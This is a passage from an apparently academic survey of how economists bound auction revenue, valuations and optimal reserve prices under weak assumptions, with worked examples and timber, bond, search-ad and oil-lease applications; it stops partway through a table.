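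Aradillas-López and colleagues showed that a seller can bound the profit from a reserve without knowing how all the valuations are related. They assume that values are private and that the price is the second-highest valuation or the reserve, whichever is higher. With n bidders, average profit at reserve r is then

π<sub>n</sub>(r) = E[max(r, v<sub>n−1:n</sub>)] − v<sub>0</sub> − (r − v<sub>0</sub>)F<sub>n:n</sub>(r),

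where E stands for the average. If the seller always sold at the reserve or the second-highest valuation, whichever was higher, she would earn the first term minus her own value for the object, v<sub>0</sub>. But when nobody will pay r, she keeps the object and does not receive r − v<sub>0</sub>. This happens with probability F<sub>n:n</sub>(r), the probability that the highest valuation is at or below r.

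Past prices give the distribution of v<sub>n−1:n</sub>, provided past reserves were too low to affect those prices. The only unknown is F<sub>n:n</sub>(r). It is at most F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(r), because whenever the highest valuation is at or below r, so is the second highest. The two probabilities are equal if the top two bidders always have the same valuation.

The lower limit is the value that F<sub>n:n</sub>(r) would have under independence. To see why correlation raises it, suppose half of the tracts are poor and half are good, and the analyst cannot tell them apart. On poor tracts, 80 percent of valuations are at or below $50, compared with 20 percent on good tracts. Valuations are independent among tracts of the same quality. With two bidders, neither will pay more than $50 on 64 percent of poor tracts and 4 percent of good ones, or 34 percent overall. The price is at or below $50 in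 66 percent of all auctions. From that figure, an analyst who assumed independence would infer that neither bidder will pay more than $50 in just 17 percent of auctions, and would therefore underestimate the risk of losing a sale by half.

The general result requires valuations to be positively related in a specific sense. The more of a bidder's rivals have valuations below some amount, the more likely hers must be to fall below it too, or at least it must be no less likely. Independent valuations meet this condition, and so do valuations that are independent apart from some feature of the object that the analyst cannot see. In the notation used earlier, the two limits are

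φ(F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(r); n − 1, n)<sup>n</sup> ≤ F<sub>n:n</sub>(r) ≤ F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(r).

Quint (2008), in *Unobserved correlation in private-value ascending auctions*, had already derived bounds on revenue and the best reserve for a similar model. These bounds can be too wide to be useful. In the example with two bidders, they put revenue from the $50 reserve between $16.67 and $41.67, so the seller cannot tell whether it is better than no reserve.

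Assuming that the price equals the second-highest valuation makes the analysis less robust than Haile and Tamer's. An analyst can restore that robustness by accepting wider bounds, as Aradillas-López, Gandhi and Quint (2013) note in their *Supplement to "Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions with Correlated Private Values"*. Assumptions 1 and 2 still place the second-highest valuation between the second-highest bid and the winning bid plus Δ, so the analyst can replace the exact distribution of v<sub>n−1:n</sub> with upper and lower bounds.

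### What the number of bidders reveals

Prices rise as more bidders take part, but they rise less if valuations are highly correlated. If all bidders in an auction have the same valuation, an extra bidder does not change the price. Aradillas-López and colleagues use this relationship to narrow the bounds.

Suppose an analyst takes auctions with three bidders and removes one bidder at random from each. One time in three, she removes the bidder with the highest valuation, and the highest remaining valuation is the original second highest. Otherwise the highest valuation is still there. If the two remaining bidders are like those in two-bidder auctions, then

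F<sub>2:2</sub>(v) = ⅓F<sub>2:3</sub>(v) + ⅔F<sub>3:3</sub>(v).

Prices in three-bidder auctions reveal F<sub>2:3</sub>(v). F<sub>3:3</sub>(v) is still unknown, but the analyst can apply the two limits to it, and any remaining uncertainty counts for only two thirds as much. She can then express F<sub>3:3</sub>(v) in terms of four-bidder auctions, and so on up to the largest auctions in her data, which have N bidders:

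F<sub>n:n</sub>(v) = Σ<sub>m=n+1,…,N</sub> [n / (m(m − 1))] F<sub>m−1:m</sub>(v) + (n/N) F<sub>N:N</sub>(v).

The last term is the only one she cannot observe, and its weight shrinks as N grows. In the example with valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100, the bounds for two-bidder auctions narrow quickly:

| Largest auctions in the data | Chance that neither bidder will pay $50 | Average revenue with a $50 reserve |
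|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders | 25–75% | $16.67 to $41.67 |
| 3 bidders | 25–50% | $29.17 to $41.67 |
| 4 bidders | 25–37.5% | $35.42 to $41.67 |
| 5 bidders | 25–31.3% | $38.54 to $41.67 |

Once the data include auctions with four bidders, the seller knows, without assuming independence, that the $50 reserve is better than no reserve, which earns $33.33.

Suppose instead that prices in two-bidder auctions were the same as before, but prices in auctions with three, four or five bidders were no higher. The same formula would then put revenue from the $50 reserve between $16.67 and $24.85, so the seller should not set it.

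In *Ascending auctions with bidder asymmetries*, Coey, Larsen and colleagues (2017) describe the bounds as sharp because independent valuations attain one limit and perfectly correlated valuations attain the other. This argument is convincing if all auctions have the same number of bidders. If the number varies, each limit assumes one of these extremes only in the largest auctions, and prices in the smaller auctions may contradict that assumption. The bounds are still correct in that case but may be wider than necessary.

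### Correlation in the timber sales

Aradillas-López and colleagues applied the method to about 1,110 Forest Service sales in Oregon, which had 2 to 11 bidders and 5.3 on average. As in Haile and Tamer's sample, these were scaled sales with short contracts, and the top two bids were usually very close. The winning bid therefore approximated the second-highest valuation well.

Because of the correlation they found between valuations, the best reserve, expected profit and bidders' gains were all substantially lower than an analyst assuming independence would conclude. Bidders gain less because a winner whose rivals have similar valuations has to pay nearly her full valuation.

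The method needs a lot of data. The Oregon sales fall into ten auction sizes, with about 110 sales per size on average, and the analyst must also compare tracts that are alike in six characteristics. Aradillas-López and colleagues therefore averaged over a fairly wide range of tracts to keep a handful of sales from dominating the estimates. Some of the measured correlation may come from this averaging, since combining dissimilar tracts makes valuations look correlated.

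### Mills and loggers

Bidders at timber sales also differ in ways the analyst can often observe. Sawmills usually have higher valuations than logging companies because they can process the timber themselves. A bidder in a sealed-bid first-price auction would consider which kind of rival she faces when deciding how much to bid, but in an English auction with private values she can stay in until the price reaches her valuation, whoever her rivals are.

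Coey and colleagues use this to prove that the bounds with correlated values remain valid when bidders differ, even if the analyst does not know which bidders are mills. Shuffling the bidders' names at random would make the bidders interchangeable without changing the highest and second-highest valuations in each auction, so the original argument would apply to the shuffled bidders.

If the analyst knows each bidder's type, she can narrow the bounds. In an example from Coey and colleagues, either two bidders who value the item at 1 or two who value it at 0 take part, with equal probability. The price is below 0.5 in half of the auctions. If the analyst ignores bidder types, her lower bound on the probability that nobody will pay 0.5 is 0.086. If she calculates the bound separately for each type and averages the results, it is 0.5, the true value.

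Raising the lower bound on F<sub>n:n</sub> reduces the highest possible profit at each reserve. The lowest possible profit does not change, because bidders of known types could still have perfectly correlated valuations. The interval for the best reserve can still narrow at both ends, because each end depends on the highest possible profit, as in Haile and Tamer's method.

Coey and colleagues tested this on 1,248 timber auctions in California between 1982 and 1989, assuming that the timber was worth $50 per thousand board feet to the seller:

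| Number of bidders | Best reserve, ignoring types | Best reserve, using types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $90.50 to $251.17 | $90.68 to $223.87 |
| 3 | $81.76 to $258.14 | $82.01 to $237.95 |
| 4 | $72.15 to $264.27 | $72.25 to $237.95 |
| 5 | $60.62 to $213.78 | $61.14 to $177.89 |
| 6 | $59.73 to $264.27 | $60.03 to $246.21 |
| 7 | $62.02 to $269.55 | $62.35 to $246.21 |

Using the types lowered the upper end by $18 to $36 but raised the lower end by no more than 52 cents. The intervals are still very wide. Under independence, Haile and Tamer's interval for tracts in Washington and Oregon was about $35 wide at similar costs. The samples and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that dropping the independence assumption makes the intervals much wider.

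The lower ends are more useful. With two bidders, the best reserve is at least $90, well above the seller's value of $50, however correlated the valuations are. The $90 bound does not account for sampling error, and it depends on using the number of bidders to narrow the bounds. That requires that a bidder's valuation does not depend on who else takes part, and that the mix of bidders in small auctions is the same as if bidders had been removed at random from larger ones.

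Coey and colleagues checked the second requirement by comparing the share of loggers across auction sizes. It ranged from 59 to 65 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. But three of the four authors had earlier used the same data to test directly whether valuations were independent of the number of bidders. They rejected independence for auctions with both mills and loggers, but not for auctions with only loggers. The table covers both kinds of auction, so its lower ends may be too high.

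### Differences the analyst cannot see

Chesher and Rosen allow for unrecorded features of an object while keeping Assumptions 1 and 2. They write each valuation as the sum of a part common to all bidders, such as the value of a good road, and a part specific to the bidder. The common part cancels out when the analyst compares valuations within the same auction.

Suppose three bidders' final bids are $60, $80 and $90, and there is no minimum increment. The lowest valuation is at least $60 by Assumption 1, and the second highest is at most $90 by Assumption 2, so the two differ by at most $30. Their bidder-specific parts also differ by at most $30, because the common part adds the same amount to both valuations. Economists use the same kind of subtraction to remove fixed differences between people in panel data, where they observe the same people repeatedly.

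Chesher and Rosen combine such comparisons across auctions to obtain sharp bounds on the distribution of the bidder-specific part. The comparisons only limit how far apart valuations in an auction can be, so they cannot rule out that all bidders had nearly the same valuation, which is the worst case for a seller setting a reserve. They are also uninformative in auctions with only two bidders.

A more precise answer requires more assumptions. In *Estimation in English auctions with unobserved heterogeneity*, Hernández, Quint and Turansick (2020) criticize the Aradillas-López approach for giving only bounds and for needing wide variation in participation. They also split valuations into a common and a bidder-specific part, but assume that the two parts are independent of each other and of the number of bidders, and that the price equals the second-highest valuation. Prices from auctions with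 two different numbers of bidders are then enough to identify the model exactly.

Quint describes an application of a version of this approach to 15,000 vehicle sales on eBay. Recorded characteristics explained 83 percent of the variation in log prices, unrecorded features 11 percent, and differences between bidders only 6 percent. Assuming independent valuations would have overstated buyers' gains by 260 percent.

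Better records can also help. Quint cites a study of eBay listings in which a standard set of characteristics explained at most 15 percent of price differences within a product category, while a machine learning model that used the full listing explained 48 percent. Much of what economists call unobserved was therefore visible in the listing, but about half of the variation remained unexplained.

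Armstrong (2013), in *Bounds in auctions with unobserved heterogeneity*, studies the same problem in first-price sealed-bid auctions, where bidders bid less than their valuations by an amount that depends on how they expect their rivals to bid. He assumes that bidders are in equilibrium and that their valuations are independent given everything they know about the object. Under these assumptions, a bidder's average profit is the gap between the highest possible bid and the average winning bid, divided by n − 1.

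Suppose each auction has three bidders. For half of the objects, bids go up to $60 and the average winning bid is $50. For the other half, bids go up to $100 and the average winning bid is $90. The highest bid is $10 above the average winning bid in both cases, so each bidder earns $5 on average. An analyst who cannot tell the objects apart sees bids of up to $100 and an average winning bid of $70, and calculates a profit of $15. Competition seems weak because many of the pooled bids are much lower than $90.

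This error never understates profit, because the highest bid in the pooled data cannot be below the average of the highest bids for each kind of object. Armstrong therefore treats the mistaken estimate as an upper bound. Average profit in the example is between $0 and $15, and an analyst who has only the winning bids cannot narrow this range. Similar reasoning bounds the average valuation and the average valuation of the winner. The upper bound on profit also limits the cost of preparing a bid, since nobody would enter if that cost exceeded the expected profit.

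Armstrong used the method to bound how much value would be lost if Michigan assigned highway contracts at random instead of auctioning them. This matters in practice because some governments award contracts to the firm whose bid is closest to an average of the bids, which can amount to a lottery. His bounds were somewhat conservative compared with estimates from a method that needs several bids per auction and more assumptions, but still informative. They bound averages rather than the whole valuation distribution, so they do not determine the best reserve price.

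### When a reserve changes who takes part

All the profit calculations so far hold the number of bidders fixed. A higher reserve price reduces what bidders can expect to earn, so some may stay away.

The seller's bidders again have independent valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100, but each must now pay $10 to attend the auction and learn their valuation. Without a reserve, two bidders attend, because each earns $16.67 on average before the cost, and a third bidder would reduce that to $8.33. A $50 reserve would raise revenue from $33.33 to $41.67 if both bidders still came, but each would then earn only $8.33 before the cost, so one stays away. The remaining bidder pays $50 half of the time, so the reserve lowers revenue to $25. An analyst who ignored entry would therefore recommend the wrong reserve, even if she knew F exactly.

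In this example, bidders know nothing about their valuations before they decide whether to enter. Entry is selective if they know something, because bidders with higher valuations are then more likely to enter. A reserve price then mostly keeps out bidders with low valuations, which costs the seller less than losing bidders at random. To predict revenue, the seller needs to know how many bidders would stay away and how much they would have been willing to pay.

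Past auctions with the same rules may not contain this information, because the bidders who entered are not typical of all potential bidders. Matthew Gentry and Tong Li (2014) showed that analysts can recover some of it if something that affects entry varies, such as the cost of entering or the number of potential bidders. When entry becomes cheaper, for example, people with less promising valuations also enter, and their bids help bound the valuations of those who previously stayed away. With enough variation, the bounds can shrink to a single answer.

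If better objects attract more bidders, prices in past auctions rise with the number of bidders partly because the objects are better. An analyst who overlooks this will underestimate the correlation between valuations and expect too much from a reserve. Aradillas-López and colleagues show that their upper bound on profit still holds in this case, but their lower bound does not. The seller can still reject a reserve if the upper bound on its profit is too low, but she can no longer rely on the lower bound that made the $50 reserve look safe.

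### When bidders learn from one another

With common values, a bidder has no fixed valuation to bound. Suppose Ann thinks a tract is worth $90 and jumps to $85. Her rivals, who have their own estimates of how much timber it holds, all stop bidding at once. Ann infers that the tract probably holds less timber than she thought and lowers her estimate of its value to $80. If her valuation is her final estimate, her bid exceeds it and violates Assumption 1. If it is her initial estimate, Assumption 2 can fail instead, because a bidder who has become more pessimistic may let a rival win at a price she would have beaten at the start.

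Even if an analyst could bound what bidders were willing to pay at the end of past auctions, she could not safely use those bounds to predict the effect of a new reserve price, because the new reserve would change who bids and when they stop, and therefore what bidders learn from one another.

There is some evidence that common values are not a serious problem for the timber sales in these studies. *Bidder Collusion Accounting for All Feasible Bidders*, which studies Idaho timber auctions, notes that an earlier test found no support for common values in scaled sales. But such tests can miss common values when objects have unrecorded features. Compiani, Haile and Castello Branco Sant'Anna (2019), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, found both common values and unrecorded features in sealed-bid auctions of offshore oil leases. The evidence for common values was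 less clear when they ignored the unrecorded features.

Since 2003, economists have learned to bound a seller's profit without assuming that valuations are independent or that bidders are alike. The resulting intervals are wider, or they rely on new assumptions about why some auctions attract more bidders than others. The methods for English auctions described here still require private values.

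## What if the analyst does not know what sealed-bid bidders knew?

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays her own bid, how far bidders bid below their valuations depends on what they know about one another. Auction records almost never include this information. When Haile and Tamer bounded valuations, they assumed private values but not equilibrium. Economists who study sealed-bid auctions have instead assumed equilibrium and allowed for many kinds of information, including common values.

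### Turning bids into valuations

The standard method comes from Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong (2000). In its simplest form, it assumes that bidders have independent private values and know the valuation distribution but nothing more about any particular rival. Suppose there are two bidders. Let G(b) be the share of all bids at or below b, and g(b) the slope of G at b.

If a bidder with valuation v raises her bid from b by one cent, she pays a cent more whenever she would have won anyway, which has probability G(b). In return, she also beats a rival whose bid falls within that extra cent. This has a probability of g(b) times one cent, and she then earns v − b. At her best bid the cost and the gain are equal, so

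v = b + G(b)/g(b).

With n bidders, the last term is divided by n − 1. The analyst can calculate the right-hand side from the bids and so recover the valuation behind each bid. For example, if two bidders' bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50, the formula gives v = 2b, so valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, as in the seller's first example.

The formula can fail if bidders know more than this. A bidder who values the object at $80 and knows that her only rival values it at $30 will bid just over $30. An analyst who doubles her bid will estimate her valuation at about $60.

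It can also fail if bidders know less, and the bids may not reveal the problem. Suppose two bidders each have a signal, a private estimate of the object's value. The signals are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the object is worth the average of the two signals to both bidders. In equilibrium each bids half her signal, so the bids are again spread evenly between $0 and $50.

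Yet a $50 reserve has opposite effects in the two cases. With private values, it raises average revenue from $33.33 to $41.67. With the common value, it lowers average revenue to $30.86. A bidder whose signal is $50 would not pay $50, because if she wins, her rival's signal must have been lower, and the object is then worth only $37.50 on average. Only bidders with signals above $66.67 are willing to bid, so the object goes unsold 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under private values.

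Tang (2008), in *Bounds on Revenue Distributions in Counterfactual Auctions with Reserve Prices*, proves that if the number of bidders is fixed and there is no reserve price, any distribution of bids that could come from private values could also come from common values, and vice versa.

### Bounding revenue from the bids

Tang bounds revenue without recovering values or signals. He assumes that signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. He also assumes that the object's value to a bidder rises with her own signal and never falls when a rival's signal rises, and that all bidders use the same strategy and bid more when their signals are higher.

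Under a new reserve r, the marginal bidder is the one whose signal makes her just willing to pay r. The analyst does not know her signal but can bound what she would have bid in the old auctions without a reserve.

The lower limit comes from the inversion formula. When values are not private, b + G(b)/g(b) is what the object is worth to a bidder if her strongest rival has the same signal. If she wins, her rivals' signals are usually lower, so the object is worth no more than that on average. In the two-bidder example, a bidder who used to bid less than $25 expects the object to be worth less than $50 if she wins, so she will not pay a $50 reserve.

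The upper limit holds because a winner in a second-price auction expects the object to be worth at least what she pays. With independent signals, her average payment in that auction equals her bid in a first-price auction. Anyone who used to bid more than $50 would therefore still pay $50, so the marginal bidder's old bid was between $25 and $50.

The reserve affects the remaining bidders only through the marginal bidder, who now bids exactly r. Let B(b) be the new bid of someone who used to bid b. With two bidders and independent signals, it satisfies

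B′(b) = [b + G(b)/g(b) − B(b)] × g(b)/G(b).

The analyst solves this equation once for each limit on the marginal bidder's old bid, starting from B = r at that limit. The two solutions give two possible new bids for every old bid. Applying them to past winning bids gives an upper and a lower limit on the probability that revenue falls below any given amount. If signals are correlated, the method is the same, but G and g describe the highest rival bid in auctions where the bidder herself bid b.

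In the example, average revenue from the $50 reserve is between $0 and $41.67. It is $41.67 if values are private, and close to $0 if the object's value to each bidder depends almost entirely on her rival's signal. Any reserve could yield less on average than the $33.33 the seller earns without one, so the seller can't be sure that a reserve would help.

The range is much narrower with more bidders. Suppose there are five, with bids spread evenly between $0 and $80, as they would be if private valuations were spread evenly between $0 and $100. The marginal bidder's old bid was then between $40 and $50, and the seller earns between $62.69 and $67.19 with the $50 reserve, compared with $66.67 without a reserve.

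### Municipal bonds

Tang applied the method to 6,721 auctions in which US state and local governments sold bonds between 2004 and 2006. The bidders were mostly investment banks planning to resell the bonds. A bank that has already arranged its resales knows what the bonds are worth to it, so its valuation is private. Otherwise, it could learn something from its rivals' estimates. Tang could not tell from the records which case applied.

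He estimated the bounds for a typical series of bonds with four bidders, adjusting the bids for differences between bonds. Prices are per $100 of face value:

| Reserve | Chance that nobody meets it |
|---|---|
| $98 | 5–13% |
| $99 | 15–39% |
| $100 | 36–69% |
| $101 | 59–88% |

Tang assumed that a government whose bonds did not sell could raise $95.71 elsewhere. The best reserve was then between $96.12 and $99.21. With a reserve of $96.26, the government would earn at least $99.16 on average. No reserve could earn it more than $99.29 on average, so it would lose at most 13 cents compared with the best reserve. These figures ignore sampling error.

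The method also covers a switch to a second-price auction, which is simpler because the inversion formula gives the exact bid of everyone who still takes part, and only the marginal bidder is uncertain. In the published version, *Bounds on revenue distributions in counterfactual auctions with reserve prices* (2011), Tang concludes that either format with its best reserve price would raise revenue very little.

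### Allowing any information

Tang's bidders each have a single signal and all use the same strategy. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021) drop both restrictions in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*. Bidders may know a lot or a little, some may know more than others, and what they know may change from one auction to the next. The analyst assumes only that they are in equilibrium given whatever they know.

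Because of a result by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the analyst does not need to check every kind of information the bidders might have had. The result uses an imaginary mediator who knows the object's value and privately recommends a bid to each bidder. The recommendations form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no bidder can gain by bidding something else, given what she infers from her own recommendation. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2016 that the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in an ordinary equilibrium under some information. The analyst can therefore treat each recorded bid as a recommendation that the bidder chose to follow.

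Take an object with a common value v. Let q(b) be the share of auctions with the list of bids b, and p(v | b) the unknown probability that the object is worth v when the bids are b. Write u<sub>i</sub>(b; v) for bidder i's profit. For every bidder i, every bid a she makes and every alternative a′, the obedience constraint is

Σ<sub>v</sub> Σ<sub>b: b<sub>i</sub>=a</sub> q(b) p(v | b) [u<sub>i</sub>(b; v) − u<sub>i</sub>(a′, b<sub>−i</sub>; v)] ≥ 0.

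The bracketed term is what she loses by switching from a to a′ while her rivals' bids, b<sub>−i</sub>, stay the same. The constraint requires this loss to average at least zero over all the auctions in which she bids a.

To test a candidate distribution that gives each value v the probability h(v), the analyst adds the condition

h(v) = Σ<sub>b</sub> q(b) p(v | b) for every v.

The analyst knows q from the data and has chosen a candidate h, so only the probabilities p(v | b) are unknown. Every condition is linear in these probabilities, so standard linear programming software can check whether any p(v | b) satisfies all the conditions. The sharp identified set contains every h that passes this check. A similar program gives the highest and lowest average value directly. If bidders know their own private valuations, there is a separate obedience constraint for each combination of valuation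 and bid.

### An example with two possible bids

Suppose two bidders compete for an oil lease that is worth $100 if there is oil and nothing if there isn't. Bids must be multiples of $20, and a coin toss settles ties. In the records, each bidder bids $20 half the time and $40 half the time, independently of the other.

Let A be the lease's average value when both bid $20, B when one bids $20 and the other $40, and C when both bid $40. Three obedience constraints determine the answer:

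- A $20 bidder must not prefer to bid $0. She wins only by tying with another $20 bid, so A ≥ 20.
- A $20 bidder must not prefer to bid $40. She would then always beat a $20 bid and would tie with a $40 bid, so ½(A − 20) ≥ (A − 40) + ½(B − 40), or A + B ≤ 100.
- A $40 bidder must not prefer to bid $0, so (B − 40) + ½(C − 40) ≥ 0, or 2B + C ≥ 120.

The average value of all the leases is (A + 2B + C)/4. The first and third constraints make it at least $35, which is also the average winning bid. The first two imply that B is at most $80. Since C cannot exceed $100, the average is at most $70. The remaining constraints don't narrow the range:

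| Bids | Share of auctions | Chance of oil, lowest case | Chance of oil, highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $20 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| One $20, one $40 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Both $40 | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| All auctions | 100% | 35% | 70% |

A candidate distribution with a 50 percent chance of oil passes the test, but one with an 80 percent chance fails because someone who bid $20 would have done better by bidding more.

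### Predicting revenue under new rules

To bound revenue in a new auction, Syrgkanis and colleagues add a second set of obedience constraints for the new rules and require the distribution of values to be the same under both sets. A single linear program then finds the lowest or highest revenue or total surplus, without recovering what bidders knew.

The program lets bidders' information change along with the rules, which can make the bounds very wide. Suppose the seller of the oil leases wants to predict revenue from more auctions under the *same* rules. Past revenue averaged $35, but the program gives a range from $0 to $70. Revenue is $70 if 70 percent of leases have oil, both bidders know which ones, and both bid $100 for those. It is $0 if 35 percent have oil, neither bidder knows anything about which ones, and both bid $0. Each then expects to earn $17.50 from the tie, while a $20 bid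 would win for certain but earn only $15. Revenue can be this low partly because the bid steps are large, since a bidder who could bid $1 would do so.

The analyst can narrow the range by assuming that bidders would know the same things under the new rules, and then looking for bids in the old and new auctions that the same information could support. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) show in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* that this also requires only a finite number of linear inequalities when there are finitely many values, bidders and bids.

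In the oil example, this rules out zero revenue. The bidders who bid $40 would have preferred to bid $20 unless the lease was worth at least $50 to them on average. Some of them must have believed it was worth at least $50. A bidder who believed it was worth $50 would rather bid $20 and earn $30 than tie at zero and earn $25.

Assuming that bidders' information stays the same is reasonable for a small change in the reserve price, but less so if the new rules would give bidders a reason to investigate the object more carefully, or if new bidders would arrive. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) considers a similar problem in market entry, where past data contain nothing about a new competitor's circumstances. The analyst can leave those circumstances unrestricted and accept a wider range of possible outcomes.

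### Simulations, search ads and oil leases

Syrgkanis and colleagues tested their method on simulated common-value auctions with values and bids from 0 to 20. When they assumed the correct family of distributions, the bounds with unlimited data were narrow. Small samples widened them, sometimes by a lot:

| Family | True parameter | Unlimited data | 500 auctions (95% confidence) | 100 auctions (95% confidence) |
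|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.2 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Poisson | 4 | 4.0–4.5 | 3.0–5.5 | 1.5–6.5 |
| Geometric | 0.2 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.15–0.28 | 0.04–0.66 |

Without assuming a family, they could still recover the average value accurately from unlimited data, but the bounds on its standard deviation were wide.

They then studied two weeks of auctions for 13 search keywords on Microsoft's Bing. Advertisers bid for places beside the search results and pay per click, at prices that depend on lower bids. They assumed that advertisers knew their own private valuations but made no assumption about what else advertisers knew. To keep the calculation manageable, they also assumed that an advertiser's valuation was unrelated to her rivals' bids once her own bid was known.

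Syrgkanis and colleagues also predicted revenue from a first-price auction for one advertising slot between the two highest bidders. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals for the first five keywords, with valuations rescaled to run from 0 to 20 and bids from 0 to 10:

| Keyword | Top bidder's average valuation, any distribution | Top bidder's average valuation, truncated normal | First-price revenue, any distribution |
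|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14–12.87 | 4.06–12.09 | 0.48–9.83 |
| 1 | 4.88–7.35 | 6.00 | 3.84–5.19 |
| 2 | 1.00–20.00 | 7.00–19.48 | 0.01–10.00 |
| 3 | 1.61–4.00 | 2.01 | 0.05–2.05 |
| 4 | 7.51–11.02 | 9.00 | 4.92–8.41 |

The revenue predictions are useful for keywords 1 and 4 but almost uninformative for keyword 2. For keyword 3, the upper end of the prediction is about 40 times the lower end, although Syrgkanis and colleagues call it tight. Across all 13 keywords, the median range is 3.9 wide on the 10-point scale.

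Assuming a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve cut off at 0 and 20) often reduced the range for the average valuation to a single number. That precision comes from the assumed shape, and probably also from testing only a limited grid of distributions.

The analyst can also narrow the bounds by assuming that bidders have some minimum amount of information. For example, the analyst might assume that all bidders see a common signal within a certain distance of the object's true value, while allowing that they may know more. In simulations where the signal was within 2 of the true value, assuming this made the identified set much smaller.

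Syrgkanis and colleagues tried the same assumption on 584 offshore oil leases with two bidders each. With a truncated normal distribution and no limit on information, the mean of the normal distribution before truncation could be anywhere from zero to about $4,000 per acre. The average bid was $991. Assuming more accurate signals narrowed this range significantly. Syrgkanis and colleagues suggest showing results for several limits, since the analyst rarely knows how accurate bidders' signals were.

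### How little could a first-price auction earn?

An analyst who knows the distribution of values can bound revenue without any bids. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, find the lowest distribution of winning bids that any information and any equilibrium could produce. Their *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures: A Short Introduction* (2018) works through a case with two bidders and a common value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On the seller's scale of $0 to $100, average revenue must be between $16.67 and $50.

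Revenue can't fall further because a bidder could then profit by raising her low bids. Suppose the bidders are equally likely to win, and let β(v) be the winning bid when the object is worth v. If one of them raises every bid below β(w) to β(w), she wins whenever the object is worth less than w, instead of half of the time. For this not to pay,

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>w</sup> [v − β(w)] dv ≤ ½ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>w</sup> [v − β(v)] dv.

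The lowest winning bids that satisfy this at every w are β(v) = v/3, which average $16.67. Bidders make these bids in equilibrium if their two signals are independent and the object's value equals the higher signal. In that equilibrium, a bidder who raises her bid wins more often, but the extra wins are worth just enough to cover her higher payments.

The range is even wider when the two bidders' valuations are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $100, as in the seller's first example, but the bidders may not know their own valuations. The general formula in the 2017 paper gives a minimum revenue of $9.59. Revenue can be as high as $66.67 if bidders know roughly what the highest valuation is but not whose it is, because they then compete away all their profit. The standard model predicts $33.33. Bergemann and colleagues find that the range of possible outcomes is much smaller if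 bidders at least know their own valuations.

Their bound is the best possible for a seller who knows the distribution of values, but it can be loose for an analyst who uses it in reverse to infer values from bids. Syrgkanis and colleagues give an example with two bidders in which the winning bid is always the same, say $10. The object must then be worth exactly $10 on average. If it were worth more, a bidder who sometimes lost could bid slightly over $10 and always win. But if the object could be worth up to $100, the reversed bound allows an average of up to $19. The reversed bound is looser because it uses only the profits from raising low bids to a common level, whereas the linear program includes every alternative to the bids in the data.

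Unrestricted information is a bigger problem for predicting revenue from a second-price auction than from a first-price auction. Even if bidders know their own valuations, the second-price auction has an equilibrium in which one bids extremely high, the others bid nothing, and the winner pays nothing. The lower bound on revenue is therefore zero unless the analyst rules out such strategies. The first-price auction's revenue guarantee is positive, and it remains positive, though smaller, under a weaker condition than equilibrium. Zhang (2026) applies this condition to bidding algorithms in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*.

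## What can be bounded if bidders are not in equilibrium?

In equilibrium, each bidder chooses her best bid given what she expects from her rivals, and those expectations must be correct on average. Economists have relaxed this last requirement in three main ways, listed here roughly from the weakest assumption to the strongest: bidders may act on wrong beliefs, they may still be learning how to bid, or they may be close to equilibrium without reaching it. Each assumption limits what the analyst can infer about valuations from past bids, and each leaves a different gap in predicting bids under new rules.

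### Bidders with wrong beliefs

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalizable bidding in first-price auctions*, assume that each bidder maximizes her expected profit given some belief about her rivals, and that she thinks any positive bid might win. She is also certain that her rivals do the same, that they are certain their own rivals do the same, and so on. Bids consistent with these assumptions are called rationalizable.

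Suppose two bidders have independent valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100, and both know this. A bidder who values the object at $80 will bid less than $80, because a higher bid might win at a loss. If she knows that her rival also bids below his valuation, she can rule out more bids. By bidding $40, she wins at least 40 percent of the time and expects to earn at least $16. A bid above $64 would earn less than $16 even if it always won, so she never bids that much.

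Her rival can work this out too. If neither bidder exceeds the new limit, a bid of about $43 wins at least 49 percent of the time and earns her at least $18.13, so her own limit falls to $61.87. In general, the limit after k rounds of reasoning is

B<sub>k</sub>(v) = v − π<sub>k</sub>(v),

where π<sub>k</sub>(v) is the most she can expect to earn if every rival bids as high as the previous round allows.

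This reasoning never produces a lower limit on her bid. She might bid $5 if she expects her rival to bid even less, and he might do that if he expects her to bid less than him. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that every positive bid below the equilibrium bid is rationalizable, and so are some bids above it.

Aradillas-López and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, use these limits to infer valuations. Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and let S<sub>k</sub>(b) be the valuation at which b is the highest bid that k rounds of reasoning allow. Anyone with a lower valuation must bid less than b, so

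F(S<sub>k</sub>(b)) ≤ G(b).

With one round, S<sub>1</sub>(b) = b, and the inequality is just Assumption 1 applied to all bids together. With more rounds, S<sub>k</sub>(b) is higher than b and the inequality rules out more distributions. But S<sub>k</sub> then depends on F, because bidders use F to work out how likely they are to win. The analyst therefore has to propose a distribution and test it.

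In the first-price auctions from the previous section, two bidders' bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50. Suppose the analyst knows that valuations are spread evenly from $0 up to some maximum, but doesn't know that maximum. The table shows how much she learns from each round. The second column assumes a maximum of $100, and the last row gives exact values instead of limits.

| Rounds of reasoning | Highest bid from a bidder with an $80 valuation | Lowest possible maximum valuation | Lowest average revenue in a second-price auction |
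|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80.00 | $50.00 | $16.67 |
| 2 | $64.00 | $66.67 | $22.22 |
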